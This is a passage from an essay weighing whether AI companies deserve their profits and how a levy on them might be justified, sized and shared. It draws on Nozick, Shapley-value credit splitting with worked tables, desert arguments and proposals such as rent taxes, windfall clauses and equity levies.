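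This is close to what Nozick meant by rectification. The money goes to the people whose books Anthropic took, and the company keeps the rest of its income. A wrong done to authors doesn't by itself justify a tax that benefits everyone.

It is also hard to say how much compensation is owed for a wrong like this. Suppose a baker uses $2 worth of eggs stolen from a farmer in a cake that sells for $30. She might owe the farmer only $2. But she couldn't have made the cake without the eggs, so the farmer might ask for a share of the $30.

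### Splitting the credit with the Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit among people who produce something together. If the contributors join one at a time, each one's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order.

Thomas Mulligan, the philosopher who imagined the drunken executive, applies this method to AI in *What Do AI Companies Deserve?* (2026). He separates what AI companies contribute to their models from what comes from others, such as public training data and some of the algorithms. He concludes that the companies deserve only part of their income, and that this part is "plausibly small".

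Suppose a model is worth 100 with both a firm and public data, and 0 without either of them.

| Order of joining | The firm adds | The data add |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, then data | 0 | 100 |
| Data, then firm | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

Each therefore gets credit for 50. The 100 has to be what remains after costs, or the split is unfair to the firm. If a model earns 100 but the firm spent 60 on chips and wages, keeping only half of the revenue would leave the firm with a loss of 10. Splitting the remaining 40 would give each side 20. Firm X has $90 billion of rent after all costs and the normal return, so an equal split would credit the data with $45 billion.

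The firm's share also depends on who counts as a contributor, even when the model is the same. If published algorithms count as a third ingredient that the model can't work without, the firm's share falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. But if the firm counts as three contributors (developers, investors and the owners of its computers) and the data as one, each of the four gets 25 percent, so the firm's side gets 75 percent.

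*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) shows the problem with an image generator trained on pictures from several brands. When the researchers divided Google's 30 images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, the two brands' combined share of the royalties rose. The researchers propose a version of the method that prevents this increase. It works for images because people can count them, but no similar unit exists for comparing an engineer with a library.

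Another assumption is that neither side can produce anything alone. If the firm could build a model worth 40 using only licensed material, its credit would rise to 70 and the public data's would fall to 30. Competition would also change the split. If either of two equally capable firms could have built the model, the public data's credit would be 67 and each firm's 17, because the second firm to join would add nothing.

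Nobody can measure these quantities precisely. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) notes that existing research measures what data contribute in technical terms such as accuracy, not in money. RadicalxChange thinks rough estimates would be enough. It cites work by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez that estimates the data's total value from the measured relationship between data and performance, and divides that value according to the mix of sources. This could help share money among publishers, musicians and programmers, but it wouldn't settle how much credit belongs to the firm.

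### Does contributing mean deserving?

Even if everyone agreed on the split, that wouldn't show who deserves the money, because something can contribute without deserving payment, as rain does to a harvest. The people who wrote the training data might deserve something, but many of them are dead. Mulligan himself accepts that a person can deserve something only because of facts about that person, so Fred can't deserve jail for David's crimes. By the same rule, a baby born this year can't deserve payment for Shakespeare's plays.

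The Shapley argument may therefore show that Firm X doesn't deserve half of its rent without showing that the public does. Jankovic and Block similarly ask what anyone else has done to deserve Chamberlain's fortune if he doesn't deserve it. They suggest, mockingly, that the logical conclusion would be to make him burn the money or throw it in a river. But if nobody deserves the money, a government can give it to people who need it. Need would then justify the payment, and Firm X's lack of desert would only explain why it has no right to complain.

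Taxing undeserved income could also affect developers. Mulligan considers the baseball player Clayton Kershaw's $33 million salary to be mostly rent, because he would probably play for much less. Similarly, if Firm X pays a researcher $10 million for a job she would do for $1 million, $9 million of her pay is rent. If a rival offers her $9 million for a similar job, only $1 million of her pay is rent. Anyone who wants to tax Firm X's profit because it is undeserved rent has the same reason to tax the rent in her pay, and that would be a tax on earnings, which Nozick compared with forced labour.

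Many defenders of markets never claimed that people deserve what they earn. *Wages, Talents, and Egalitarianism* (Lister, 2018) discusses the economists Frank Knight, Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, who rejected that idea because prices depend partly on luck. Nozick relied on entitlement instead. He could accept every Shapley calculation and still deny that Firm X owes anything for text and algorithms that were free for anyone to use. The Shapley argument challenges people who, like Kershnar, defend AI profits as a reward for contribution.

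### Who could claim the public's share?

Sanders appeals to humanity's collective knowledge, but Avi-Yonah (2026) explains in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that the dividend in Sanders's bill would go to the American people. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole world, arguing that the world's creative work is enriching a handful of American billionaires.

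The choice greatly affects how much each person would get. The table shows each person's equal share of the $45 billion from the Shapley example for three possible groups, using rough population figures.

| Who receives it | Number of people | Each person's share |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 340 million | $132 |
| Internet users | 6 billion | $7.50 |
| Everyone | 8.3 billion | $5.40 |

Americans have a good claim to the money if the levy is justified by the fact that their courts protect Firm X and their taxes paid for some of the research it uses. Murphy and Nagel's argument lends some support to this claim, although other countries' courts also enforce the firm's contracts with customers there. If the levy is instead justified by the firm's use of humanity's knowledge, that doesn't support paying only Americans.

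Paying everyone whose work went into the model would include foreigners, but not equally. A prolific writer in English might receive a great deal, while a farmer in Chad who has never been online would get nothing. Anthropic's leaders discussed a plan of this kind in 2021. According to RadicalxChange, an internal memo proposed giving data producers equity in the model in proportion to their contributions. The memo became public as an exhibit in the authors' lawsuit. No AI company has adopted such a plan.

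If training data are a commons inherited from earlier generations, every living person has an equal claim, including the farmer. Collecting the money is difficult because there is no world tax authority. The United States could tax its AI firms and send part of the revenue abroad, though few legislators would vote for that. Money from a windfall clause could go to people anywhere, and token taxes would let each country collect some revenue from AI customers within its borders.

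Some proposals combine these groups. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want their equity levy to compensate creators as well as the wider public whose data AI firms used. In a review for *SSRN Review & Roundup*, Harpaz (2025) suggested that their article explain more fully who would benefit. Creators with a specific complaint have a stronger claim to compensation than the general public, so it would make sense to pay them first and separately.

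### How large a levy, and in what form?

These views support very different levies on Firm X.

| View | How much Firm X would owe | Most suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's entitlement theory | Compensation to people it wronged, and anything it promised | Damages, or a windfall clause |
| Murphy and Nagel | Whatever a just tax system requires | Any |
| Left-libertarianism | The rental value of the land and raw materials it uses | A tax on natural resources |
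| Data as a commons | A fair rent for the data, with no agreed amount | A charge on data or a tax on rent, paid out equally |
| Equal Shapley shares | $45 billion | A tax on rent |
| Nobody deserves rent | Up to $90 billion, minus any quasi-rent | A tax on rent |

None of these views gives much support to a compute levy in particular. Firm X bought or rented its computers from willing sellers, and customers would probably end up paying most of the levy. The best argument for the levy is the practical one that chips and electricity are easier to measure than economic rent.

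A tax on rent also has a weakness, which Faivre and Cen point out is that taxing profits does nothing to change how firms collect data. Vincent (2026) proposes a tax that might. The government would presume that a firm's AI depends on the commons and charge the firm rent unless it could show which data its models' abilities came from. This would give firms a reason to keep good records and would make them, not the public, bear the cost of uncertainty.

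Mulligan's 2026 paper proposes taxing AI systems based on how capable they are. This resembles an endowment tax, but it falls on a machine, which doesn't choose how to live and so can't lose that freedom. The tax wouldn't rise with use, so it would give the firm no reason to run the system less. However, in Mulligan's model, the tax would reduce profits from the most capable and profitable systems to a common level. Unless firms could first recover their costs, they would have little reason to build a better system than their rivals.

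Other supporters of redistribution don't rely on desert or ownership. Warren (2026), in *Why We Need to Tax AI*, gives the concentration of wealth as her reason. On this view, the right amount to redistribute depends on what people need and what AI can pay for. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* estimates what it would take to fund payments worth 11 percent of American GDP, about the size of a basic income. If the government captured 15 percent of AI rents, AI would have to become roughly five to seven times as productive as today's automation at the tasks it can do. If it captured a third, about 3.2 times would be enough. Going from a third to everything, through nationalisation, would lower the requirement by less than going from 15 percent to a third.

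But inequality is a weak reason to single out AI. A dollar from an oil heir helps a poor family as much as a dollar from an AI founder. Anyone concerned mainly with inequality should therefore prefer a broad tax on large fortunes to a tax on AI tokens, which customers would mostly pay.

Concern about power leads to a different kind of levy. Furendal thinks the case for collective ownership is strongest if AI companies could become powerful enough to threaten democratic institutions, and he doubts that redistributing their money would prevent this. Nemirovsky (2024) uses the republican idea of freedom as non-domination to criticise the power of large technology companies. On this view, people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person treats them well. A firm that gave away $251 billion a year under a windfall clause could still dominate the people who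 depend on it.

A levy paid in voting shares does more to limit the owners' power than one paid in cash. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue on LPE Project that an equity levy dilutes the owners' influence as well as their wealth. But a government that held half the votes in every large AI company would also be very powerful. Dividing the shares among several independent funds would reduce that danger, even if the levy raised no more money.
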